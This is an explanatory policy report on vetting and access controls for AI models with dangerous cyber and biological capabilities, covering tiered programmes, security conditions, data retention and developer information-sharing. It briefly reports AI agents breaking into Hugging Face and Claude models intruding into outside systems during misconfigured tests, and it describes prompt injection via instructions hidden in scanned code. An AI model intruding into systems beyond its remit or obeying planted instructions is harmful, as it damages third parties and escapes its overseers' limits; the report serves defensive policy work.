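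Blue members got so little extra because Blue access removes the filters around the model but not its training to refuse. When OpenAI asked for a program to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies, GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without the filters, while GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the program.

OpenAI had chosen requests that belong in Red, so the 2.0% figure doesn't mean that Blue is useless. Blue is for work such as analysing malware during an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Blue closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's responders unable to use leading models. It can do so only for organisations approved before an attack begins, because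 even a two-day review is too slow once an attacker is inside the network. Holders should therefore encourage likely victims to apply early.

Another reason Blue has become less useful is that, by November, OpenAI was relaxing safeguards on its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red members. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes the company's most capable cyber model, Mythos 5.2, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. An independent researcher can therefore get more from Anthropic's newest model than from OpenAI's, even though both companies require proof of identity.

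### Vetting biologists

Carter and Butchello's framework for biological tools starts with checks that a university laboratory could run on its own. At level 2 of its four risk levels, the developer checks the user's email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in the tool. At level 3, the developer also calls the user or checks a government ID, looks for publications, conference talks or a relevant employer, and confirms that the user has completed biosecurity training if a course exists. At level 4, the developer checks the specific project by reviewing its funding documents or evidence that the institution supports or oversees it, or by talking to someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

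Carter and Butchello adapted this from the way companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. When someone orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's, those companies often go further than level 4 and require signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are justified for software because it doesn't supply physical material, so a user with a dangerous design would still have to get past a DNA company. That reasoning fails for a tool that helps people disguise sequences from DNA companies' screening, so the developer of such a tool should also ask for the biosafety officer's signature.

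Commercial programmes for biologists publish less about their requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August 2026 that the company was working with the US government to set up access for life sciences professionals and had enrolled the first participants. Drug developers and other researchers now get access to Mythos 5.2 through the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the program's members as vetted but gives no admission criteria. Revealing less may be justified in biology, where an attacker who gets through could do far more damage. But honest biologists still need to know what to prepare, and a requirement such as a biosafety officer's signature would be hard to fake even if it were public.

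OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes another, narrower route, open to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company and apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, which are relevant to misuse. The contract requirement is much less relevant, and it excludes careful laboratories that aren't already customers.

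### Clearing people who work with pathogens

The United States has vetted people for access to dangerous pathogens and toxins for more than two decades. Its Federal Select Agent Program covers those that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the agriculture department's animal and plant health service run the program. Their rules prohibit anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies.

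Even at a registered laboratory, each person who needs access must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration and other records. The law bars several groups outright, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people committed to a mental institution by a court. Officials can also turn away someone they reasonably suspect of links to terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years. Rules adopted in 2012 also require laboratories to judge each person's suitability before granting access to the most dangerous agents, and to keep assessing it afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues.

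As in this arrangement, an organisation seeking access to Anthropic's higher tiers qualifies first and then names its users. But the FBI checks the individuals itself and can search records that a private employer can't, whereas Anthropic relies on each employer's word that it has run background checks.

The anthrax attacks of 2001 showed how much damage an approved insider could do. Letters containing anthrax spores, sent to politicians and news organisations, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute for two decades and had helped the FBI examine evidence from the letters. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found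 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from.

If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, almost every criterion in this section would have favoured him. He was who he said he was, and he had a legitimate purpose, rare expertise, a long record and a respected employer. An expert panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it when he was hired.

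Holders who investigated applicants' mental health would do more harm than good in most cases. Very many people have had psychiatric treatment and almost none of them go on to attack anyone, so holders would refuse many harmless people and give others a reason to avoid treatment. Colleagues' observations are probably more useful, since threats and strange behaviour at work are more direct signs of danger than a diagnosis. Colleagues also see the applicant every day, so they have more chances to notice a problem than someone reviewing an application once.

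A holder that can't identify dangerous users can still limit how many people have access. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 would misuse their access. If a hundred organisations have 75 users each, the expected number of dangerous users is 0.75. Capping each organisation at 25 users cuts that number by two-thirds, to 0.25, without anyone having to judge character, though some honest staff lose a tool they could have used.

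### How many mistakes a check makes

A vetting process can make two kinds of mistake: admitting a malicious applicant and refusing a legitimate one. If N people apply and m of them are malicious, and if the check stops a share s of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses a share f of the rest, then:

malicious applicants admitted = m × (1 − s)

legitimate applicants refused = (N − m) × f

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of whom are malicious, and the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the others. It lets in one malicious applicant and refuses about 500 legitimate ones. These rates are invented, but they show that when attackers are rare, most of the people a check refuses can be legitimate.

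| Check | Malicious applicants | Share stopped | Share of others refused | Malicious admitted | Legitimate refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 90% | 5% | 1 | About 500 |
| Looser | 10 | 70% | 1% | 3 | About 100 |
| Stricter | 10 | 99% | 20% | 0.1 | About 2,000 |
| More attackers | 100 | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 |

In the starting example, the holder refuses about 509 people, only nine of whom are malicious. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and holders shouldn't share lists of refused applicants as lists of suspects.

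A stricter check is worthwhile if the attackers it keeps out would do more harm than the legitimate applicants it refuses would do good. Compared with the looser check, the starting check keeps out two more attackers and refuses about 400 more legitimate applicants, or about 200 for each attacker. The stricter check refuses nearly 1,700 more legitimate applicants for each additional attacker it keeps out. The starting check is the best of the three if admitting one attacker is worse than refusing 200 legitimate applicants but not as bad as refusing 1,700.

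Biology and cybersecurity probably fall at different points on this scale. One person with a new pathogen could kill millions, so a holder could reasonably refuse thousands of biologists to stop one attacker. Most cyberattacks do far less damage, and refusing a defender may leave a hospital or a water company with flaws that someone else will find. Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, so refusals are already hindering defensive work.

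Letting people reapply changes the results a great deal. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If everyone the holder refuses tries once more, the number of legitimate applicants left out falls from about 500 to 25, while the expected number of attackers admitted rises from 1 to 1.9. That is a very good tradeoff, but attackers will keep trying after most honest people have given up, and an attacker who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting in at least once. With Anthropic's seven-day wait, five attempts could take little more than a month. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because reviewers can remember an applicant and an applicant can learn from a refusal. A holder should make sure that reviewers see all of an applicant's earlier attempts, including those made under another company's name.

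Adding more checks helps less than it seems to. Two checks that each stop 90% of attackers will together stop 99% only if they are independent. A well-made front company has a genuine registration number, a working website and a friendly client, so it may pass every check that relies on paperwork. A second such check would then stop few additional attackers, and it would still turn away more legitimate applicants. Calling a client whom the reviewer found independently is more useful than asking for another certificate.

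A holder can estimate how often it wrongly refuses or approves applicants. It can have a second reviewer reconsider a random sample of refusals, and it can pay testers to submit false applications and count how many are approved. OpenAI says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but outsiders would learn much more from a measured error rate.

### Do these criteria favour rich institutions?

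Carter and Butchello say that measures of legitimacy often favour people at well-funded, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A researcher at a famous university has an institutional email address, a list of publications and a biosafety office, while an equally careful researcher at a two-year-old laboratory in Nairobi may have none of these.

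An average error rate can hide a much higher rate among small or new organisations. In the starting example, suppose 1,000 of the legitimate applicants come from such organisations, and the holder wrongly refuses 30% of them but only 2.2% of the other legitimate applicants. It still refuses about 500 legitimate applicants in total, so it can still report an error rate of 5%.

There is a reasonable case for favouring large organisations, because they have more to lose from a scandal and a flaw that a major software supplier fixes may protect millions of people. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to consider whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. But a member that can do a lot of good isn't necessarily safe. Ivins worked at one of the best-established laboratories in his field. Small teams and volunteers also maintain some of the software that large organisations depend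 on, so excluding them can leave everyone exposed.

Anthropic has reduced the problem in two ways. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can get Defense Access with little more than an ID and a description of their work, and small testing firms can qualify for Red Team Access without belonging to a professional body. Solo researchers still can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their record is. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, which will help those that can't afford to use the model but not those that fail the vetting.

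The people Carter and Butchello interviewed suggested several remedies. One wanted a person to weigh each applicant's evidence, because an automated check can't recognise a good reason for a missing document. Another wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Flexible criteria would let reviewers accept a reasonable explanation in place of a publication list. Small developers may not have the staff time for all of this, so the framework also proposes shared platforms that would vet users for many tools at once.

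A shared platform could let a funder or a research partner vouch for people it knows. This would help a new laboratory with an established collaborator, but it could also shut out scientists without such connections. One foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies hasn't needed formal checks because it has mostly worked with people it already knew. That arrangement costs little and is probably quite safe, but it doesn't help anyone the foundation doesn't know. Where a platform is housed also matters, because some foreign scientists might not trust one that the US government runs. One interviewee pointed out that scientists may avoid identifying themselves because they fear funding cuts or intimidation over their research interests. A platform's operators should therefore collect as little personal information as they can and tell users who will see it.

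### A model set of criteria

A holder starting a new programme could use the following seven rules. They borrow from the existing schemes and try to correct their weaknesses.

1. Verify the organisation, its owners and the person applying. Without this, a banned user can return under another name, and a hostile buyer can acquire access by acquiring the company. Members should report any change of ownership.
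2. Confirm the work with someone other than the applicant, such as a client, a funder or a biosafety officer. The reviewer should find that person's contact details independently, because an attacker can supply a false referee.
3. Accept several kinds of proof of skill, including a free practical test under supervision. A test shows whether someone can work safely, and it doesn't require them to have worked for a well-known employer.
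4. Approve users by name, limit their number and renew each approval at least every three years. Colleagues need a confidential way to report concerns, since an insider may become dangerous long after passing the first check.
5. Publish the grounds for refusing applicants because of their country or customers. Firms can then decide whether to apply, and outsiders can see whether the holder treats its own government's contractors more leniently than those of other governments.
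6. Grant the lowest tier that covers the work, in one field at a time. A firm that only analyses malware doesn't need to write exploits, and experience in cybersecurity isn't a reason to trust someone with pathogen design.
7. Explain refusals, have a different person review them on request and keep a record of repeated applications. A second review can rescue most of the legitimate applicants whom the first one wrongly refused, and the record makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying until a reviewer makes a mistake.

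## Choosing the form of access and its security conditions

Vetting makes misuse less likely, but the form of access determines how much damage a dishonest member or a thief can do. A holder can, for example, hand over a report, a login or the model itself. The four main forms of access differ in what a member can do, what the holder can see and whether the holder can withdraw access.

### Four forms of access

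| Form | What a member can do | What the holder can see | Can the holder withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results only | Order a piece of work and receive a report or a patch | Everything, if the holder runs the model itself | Yes, except for results already delivered |
| Hosted access | Write its own requests and read the replies | Requests and replies, unless the member has an exemption | Yes, within minutes, except for saved replies |
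| Weights inside a protected facility | Study and alter the model on site | Whatever the facility records and shares | Yes, if the holder or a trusted operator controls the facility |
| Full copy of the weights | Anything, including removing the safeguards | Nothing | No |

A water company that wants to find flaws in its pump-control software could receive finished results only. The model's holder or an approved security firm would run the model and send back a list of flaws with patches. The water company's staff couldn't send requests to the model, so they couldn't ask for an attack on another company's pumps. This suits a small utility with no security staff. But its engineers can't use the model to follow up their own hunches, and whoever runs the model learns where the pumps are weak.

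With hosted access, the engineers query the model themselves. If the model's holder closes the engineers' accounts, any exploit they have already saved will keep working until someone patches the flaw. Hosted users also can't examine the model's inner workings or freely retrain it, which rules out some kinds of research.

Researchers who need the weights can work with them inside a protected facility without taking a copy away. The same arrangement suits organisations whose networks have no internet connection. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, agreed in 2025 to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, one of its supercomputers.

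Such a facility has to stop people from copying the weights, and a slow outbound connection helps a lot. A thief could send out a one-terabyte model in just over two hours at a gigabit per second, but would need about three months at a megabit per second. Guards also have to stop people from leaving with hard drives. The holder's control over the model depends on who runs the building. If a government puts the weights on its own isolated network, the holder may be unable to see how the model is used or switch it off.

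### The LLaMA leak

Meta shared full copies of its LLaMA language models with a vetted group in 2023. On 24 February it announced the four models, which had 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for the weights. It approved applicants case by case and licensed the models only for non-commercial research. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were passing the files directly between their own computers, so there was no central copy to delete.

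By mid-March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software for running LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had retrained the smallest model to follow instructions for less than $600. Both projects were useful, but an attacker with a stolen cyber model would also want to run it in private and change its behaviour. LLaMA was far weaker than the cyber models of 2026, so we can learn more from the leak about containment than about harm.

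A licence works by threatening punishment, so it restrains people who can be identified and have something to lose. Meta's licence probably did deter established companies from building products on the leaked files. It couldn't stop every recipient from sharing them, and one leak was enough. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

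If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Vetting that would be excellent for a hosted service is therefore inadequate for a large group with full copies. A holder could put a hidden mark in each copy to trace a leak, which would make punishment more likely but wouldn't bring the weights back. Outsiders can also get into a hosted service, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview showed, but the holder can then shut them out.

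### What the security conditions prevent

Anthropic and OpenAI give members of their programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak, hosted access and keep the weights themselves. A member's login is therefore the easiest thing to steal, and most of the programmes' security conditions protect it. The companies rely on members' word that they meet some of these conditions. They enforce others technically, so access doesn't work unless the member meets them.

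| Condition | What it helps prevent | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key or other phishing-resistant login | Use of a stolen password | Attested for the two higher tiers, and for all tiers from 15 December 2026 | Enforced for individuals, who need a hardware key |
| Single sign-on (one company login for all tools) | Former staff keeping forgotten accounts | Attested for the highest tier | Required for Red; members must enforce it themselves |
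| Short-lived credentials | Long use of a leaked key | Enforced | No published time limit |
| Approved network addresses | Use of a stolen key from elsewhere | No published rule | Enforced by default for GPT-6 Cyber's API |
| Company-controlled devices | Malware on a home computer taking over a session | Attested for the two higher tiers | No published rule |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Attacks or stolen data leaving the member's network | Attested for the two higher tiers | No published rule |
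| Background checks | Giving access to someone with a known bad record | Attested for the two higher tiers | No published rule |
| Cap on users | Access spreading through a large organisation | Enforced for the two higher tiers | No published number |

Hardware keys protect against phishing, in which a thief sets up a fake login page to collect passwords. The key is a small device holding a secret that never leaves it, and it responds only to the website where its owner registered it. An employee who uses it on a fake page gives the thief nothing that works on the real one. OpenAI requires a physical key from every individual member and doesn't accept software passkeys. It also turns off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery on those accounts, since a thief could use them to get in without the key. As a result, a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the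 account.

Unlike people, programs usually sign in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic limits lowest-tier keys to seven days, so a thief who finds one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026 that tier can't use API keys at all. Anthropic recommends that the member's program instead prove its identity through the cloud service it runs on and receive temporary credentials. This leaves no lasting key to lose, but temporary credentials might still last an hour or so, and an AI agent can do a lot of harm in that time.

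Anthropic's controls on Red Team Access are stricter than the promises it asks applicants to make. Applicants attest that they replace keys every seven days, but the Console, the site where administrators manage access, keeps their workspace inactive until they turn API keys off. The Console also enforces a user limit, and every administrator counts towards it. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

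OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that members using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must by default register the network addresses their requests come from. A stolen key then won't work from the thief's own connection, but it will still work for someone who has broken into the member's network. The list of approved addresses also doesn't limit where the member's computers can send data.

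Limits on outbound connections cover that gap. They matter even when everyone is honest, because a model testing an exploit can reach a stranger's server by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A developer's customers can make the same mistake, so a signed statement that the limits exist is weak protection.

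Anthropic and OpenAI mostly enforce conditions they can observe from their own side of the connection, such as a login, a key or a network address. They rely on members to attest to what happens inside their own offices. A holder could enforce some of these attested conditions itself, for instance by accepting connections only from devices carrying a certificate that the member installs on its managed computers. But software can't confirm that an employer ran an honest background check, so someone has to inspect the records.

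### Monitoring and confidentiality

An intruder who gets past these controls may still be detectable from their requests, though often no single request is enough to reveal them. If someone tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through, the pattern is easy to spot only by comparing the attempts. An espionage campaign might split its work across several accounts that each look ordinary.

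Comparison requires stored data. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests and replies for its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had "zero data retention", under which it stored neither. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that the company may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. A patient attacker could spread a campaign over several months, so the 30-day window will miss some misuse.

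Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Many had good reasons to want zero retention. Law firms hold privileged documents and drug companies hold confidential safety reports, and strict rules often govern who may see them. Security teams also worry because their requests describe flaws they haven't fixed yet. If a holder stores such requests from hundreds of members, it has a list of weaknesses that any intelligence service would want.

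Anthropic therefore exempts some organisations from retention for Fable or Mythos models. Members of the Cyber Verification Program whose organisations are exempt can use the programme for internal work with nothing stored. The programme normally requires human review of safety flags, which Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they are exempt from retention, so they are the members whose requests it can study least.

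Both companies have since designed systems that store the data where their own staff can't read it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one that the company developed with more than 100 organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group representing security chiefs at large US banks spent months on questions such as who should hold the encryption keys. Under the resulting system:

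1. The customer can keep its requests and replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls.
2. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to build cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen logins.
3. The software sends any alert to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to review it.

By December 2026, Anthropic's technical documentation listed the system as available to eligible organisations, but it was not yet generally available to members of the Cyber Verification Program.

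OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two places to keep the data: on the customer's own infrastructure, or in OpenAI's storage under keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the underlying content.

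OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on data retention are more alike than Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggested when it presented the companies as rivals on privacy. OpenAI also keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval to opt out. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber without retention must generally set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, and its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag. It promises written notice beforehand, which is fair to honest customers but also alerts dishonest ones to the change.

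*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that customers ask where a company stores their data, how long the data is kept and how it is used. When the holder has relaxed safeguards for a member, who can act on an alert matters just as much. Sending alerts to the member works well against an outside thief, because the member's security team can quickly tell whether a colleague made the request, but it works badly if the member itself is misusing the model or the culprit is on its security team.

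OpenAI's system is better in that case because the holder also gets a signal. But a category and severity may not distinguish an authorised attack test from a real attack, since both involve building exploits. OpenAI would then have to interrupt honest testers or let some attackers continue. A reasonable compromise for high-risk tiers would be to let the member keep the data but require it to show the relevant part to an agreed reviewer after a serious alert. The member would also need to use storage where it can't delete records unnoticed, and the holder should block access if records stop arriving.

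### Passing results to customers

The discussion so far covers a member's own work, but many of the most useful members are security firms that work for hundreds of clients the holder has never vetted. Anthropic's approach to this onward sharing depends on how much access the client has to the model.

A firm offers what Anthropic calls a managed service when its own staff run the model and give the client only finished work. For the client, this is the finished-results form of access. The water company could hire such a firm without going through Anthropic's vetting.

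In a constrained product, clients use a tool the firm has built, such as a scanner they run on their own code. They can start it and perhaps adjust some settings, but they can't give the model instructions or see its raw output. Any other product for customers is unconstrained, including a chat window where they can type their own requests.

At the start of October 2026, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services. It later opened applications for constrained products, but only at the Defense Access tier and with data retention on. Unconstrained products remain unavailable. This order is sensible because a chat window would give every client of the firm nearly the same access as the firm itself, without any of the checks.

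A malicious client can misuse even a constrained product, such as a scanner, by hiding instructions to the model in the code it scans. A firm that builds such a product should therefore test whether hidden instructions change what it does, and should limit its output to a fixed format. Managed services also have a weak point, because a finished report may legitimately contain a working exploit. The firm's staff have to judge whether the client needs the exploit or only a description of the flaw.

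OpenAI's rule is simpler. Members may not resell Daybreak, build it into products or use it for security services they sell, and those who want to serve customers must go through a separate partner programme. Both companies tell members to keep this work in a separate project or workspace from customer traffic. This prevents accidents, such as a customer-facing app using the wrong key, but it doesn't stop an employee from pasting an answer into an email to a customer. Anthropic's main sanction for serving customers without approval is removal from the programme.

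### Matching the form of access to the risk

A holder should choose the most limited form of access that still lets the member do its work. The table below uses the four risk levels from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for biological tools, but is stricter about full copies. Carter and Butchello would allow full copies even at the highest level for vetted users with a specific project. That may be acceptable for a handful of recipients, and it would help small university laboratories that may be unable to pay for hosting. But the risk of another leak like LLaMA's becomes hard to justify as the number of recipients grows, so at levels 3 and 4 the weights should by default stay on systems that the holder or a trusted operator controls.

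| Risk level | Form of access | Security conditions | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Full copy for anyone | None | No limits |
| 2, low | Full copy for identified users; hosted access for anyone | Licence for copies; ordinary login for hosted use | Any product built on hosted access; no passing on of copies |
| 3, medium | Hosted access for vetted members; protected facility for research that needs the weights | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived credentials, monitoring across requests | Managed services and approved constrained products |
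| 4, high | Hosted access for a few named users; finished results for others; protected facility only for a specific project that needs the weights | All of the above, plus controlled devices, approved addresses, outbound limits, background checks and alerts on which the holder can act | Managed services only, each with its own approval |

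## Writing the agreement between competing developers

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can set the terms for their customers, but they have to negotiate the rules for sharing dangerous capabilities, or findings about them, with each other. So far they have mostly shared findings, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). In a rare exception in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed.

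### Why each developer may hold back

Suppose six developers each discover a different jailbreak that works on all six developers' models. A developer that shares its jailbreak loses 2 units in staff time, legal risk and lost advantage, and each of the other five gains 1 unit. If all six share, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. A developer that withholds its jailbreak while the others share gains 5 and loses nothing. Each developer therefore does better by withholding, whatever the others do, but if all six withhold, each gains nothing instead of 3.

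The threat of expulsion can change this. Over ten such rounds, a developer that always shares gains 30. One that never shares gains 5 a round until the others expel it, so it comes out ahead only if it stays in for more than six rounds. These numbers are invented, but a real developer can avoid expulsion for a long time because its rivals don't know what it has found.

The most careful developers have another reason to stay out of the agreement, because they can't do much about other members' security mistakes. One leak is enough to spread a capability widely, as happened with the LLaMA weights. If each member has a 2% chance of a leak each year, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six members and 33% with twenty.

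### The linux-distros list

Operating systems built on Linux share much of their code, so one flaw can expose the customers of many rival vendors. The linux-distros mailing list gives vendors such as Red Hat and SUSE notice of unpublished flaws so they can prepare fixes during an embargo, or period of secrecy.

Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets rules for people who report software flaws to a private list of vendors, as well as for the vendors who receive the reports. Someone who finds a flaw should normally tell the developers of the affected software first, so that a fix is ready when the vendors hear about it. The finder then posts to the list and can propose a date for the embargo to end. The embargo should generally last no more than 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The vendors build and test their updates in private during that time, and when the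 embargo ends the finder must immediately disclose the flaw on a public list.

To join, a vendor needs an actively maintained system, users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. An early warning would do little for users whose vendor is slow to release fixes. Participants vouch for newcomers and debate applications in public. Even an honest vendor can fail if participants doubt that membership would help its users.

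Some participants doubt that volunteer projects can keep secrets. In a 2023 debate about an application from Rocky Linux, Neal Gompa argued that open community groups were ineligible for this reason. Stanley (2023), in *linux-distros list membership application*, questioned whether this was a preconception. Debian, a volunteer project, has long been a member, so a community can meet the requirement if only a few people handle the secrets. Companies must also limit access internally. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, wrote that putting an embargoed flaw in a bug tracker open to all of a member's staff would break the list's policy.

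Openwall publishes figures that let outsiders check whether the time limit works. Between January and October 2026, the list handled 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.7 days and a mean of 8.6. The longest lasted almost 58 days, and in five of the ten months at least one embargo ran past 17 days. The limit is therefore usually followed, with some exceptions, and most flaws become public quickly.

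AI is making even short embargoes harder to justify. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. Coopersmith (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that other maintainers facing a flood of reports seemed to agree. An earlier message in that thread, from the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026), quotes a developer who now publishes fixes at once but leaves unneeded details out of the accompanying notes, and the objection that vendors then miss fixes that matter for security. A group of AI developers would face the same choice, since their models make rediscovery so easy.

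### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The information goes only to member firms and, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, is of three kinds: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as people trying to break into a developer's systems; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

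The members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. If one developer explains how its model learned to design pathogens, a rival may use the explanation to test its own model but not to improve that model's ability in biology. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a researcher who has read the explanation can't forget it when working on the next model.

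According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data for dual-use requests. Its May 2026 brief says the sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms but gives no figures. Figures like Openwall's, showing how many reports members exchanged and how quickly they acted, would make that claim much easier to judge.

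The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page describes three main criteria for joining. A firm must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record of safety work, including review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer six months behind the leaders could still qualify. But members' representatives make up the Forum's board, so an applicant is asking to join a body its competitors control.

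### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The Forum's agreement allows members to tell one another about dangerous capabilities but doesn't settle when they should tell everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide this in 2026, after they separately tested unreleased models and found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies did not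 name the affected algorithms in the statement. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are new methods designed to resist quantum computers.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the government of faster progress than expected. The companies hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, disputed reports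 that it had requested a pause. The joint statement did not announce a pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument for continuing such research.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. This gave defenders guidance without showing attackers which algorithms were weak, but the public didn't know which ones were weak either, or how badly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described growing speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. People also confused the secret findings with separate work on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had already published. By 2 December officials had said there was no immediate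 threat, but without further details this didn't stop the speculation.

In this case organisations have to replace the affected cryptography, because there is no patch to install as there would be for a software flaw. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish their own migration until the first half of 2027, so a 14-day embargo would be reckless. Indefinite secrecy isn't safe either, because two companies found such weaknesses separately within months and a third could find them too.

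### What the members should sign

An agreement between rivals should start with rules for admitting members. If one member can veto applicants, it can keep out a competitor, while a simple majority could force a careful developer to trust a firm it considers insecure. With six members, a two-thirds rule would require four votes. The members should publish their criteria and give written reasons for a refusal, and the applicant should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for any of them. The same two-thirds majority could expel a member, with the accused firm abstaining. That firm should get a hearing, but the group can stop sending it new findings in the meantime.

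A duty to reciprocate is harder to write. A quota would encourage trivial reports, and the Forum warns in its brief that a flood of low-value information burdens recipients. It would be better to require members to report any serious weakness that is likely to affect another member's model, and any test result that crosses an agreed danger threshold. A senior officer could sign a statement every three months that the company has complied. The linux-distros list also asks members for useful work, such as keeping statistics. Smaller developers that find less could contribute this way.

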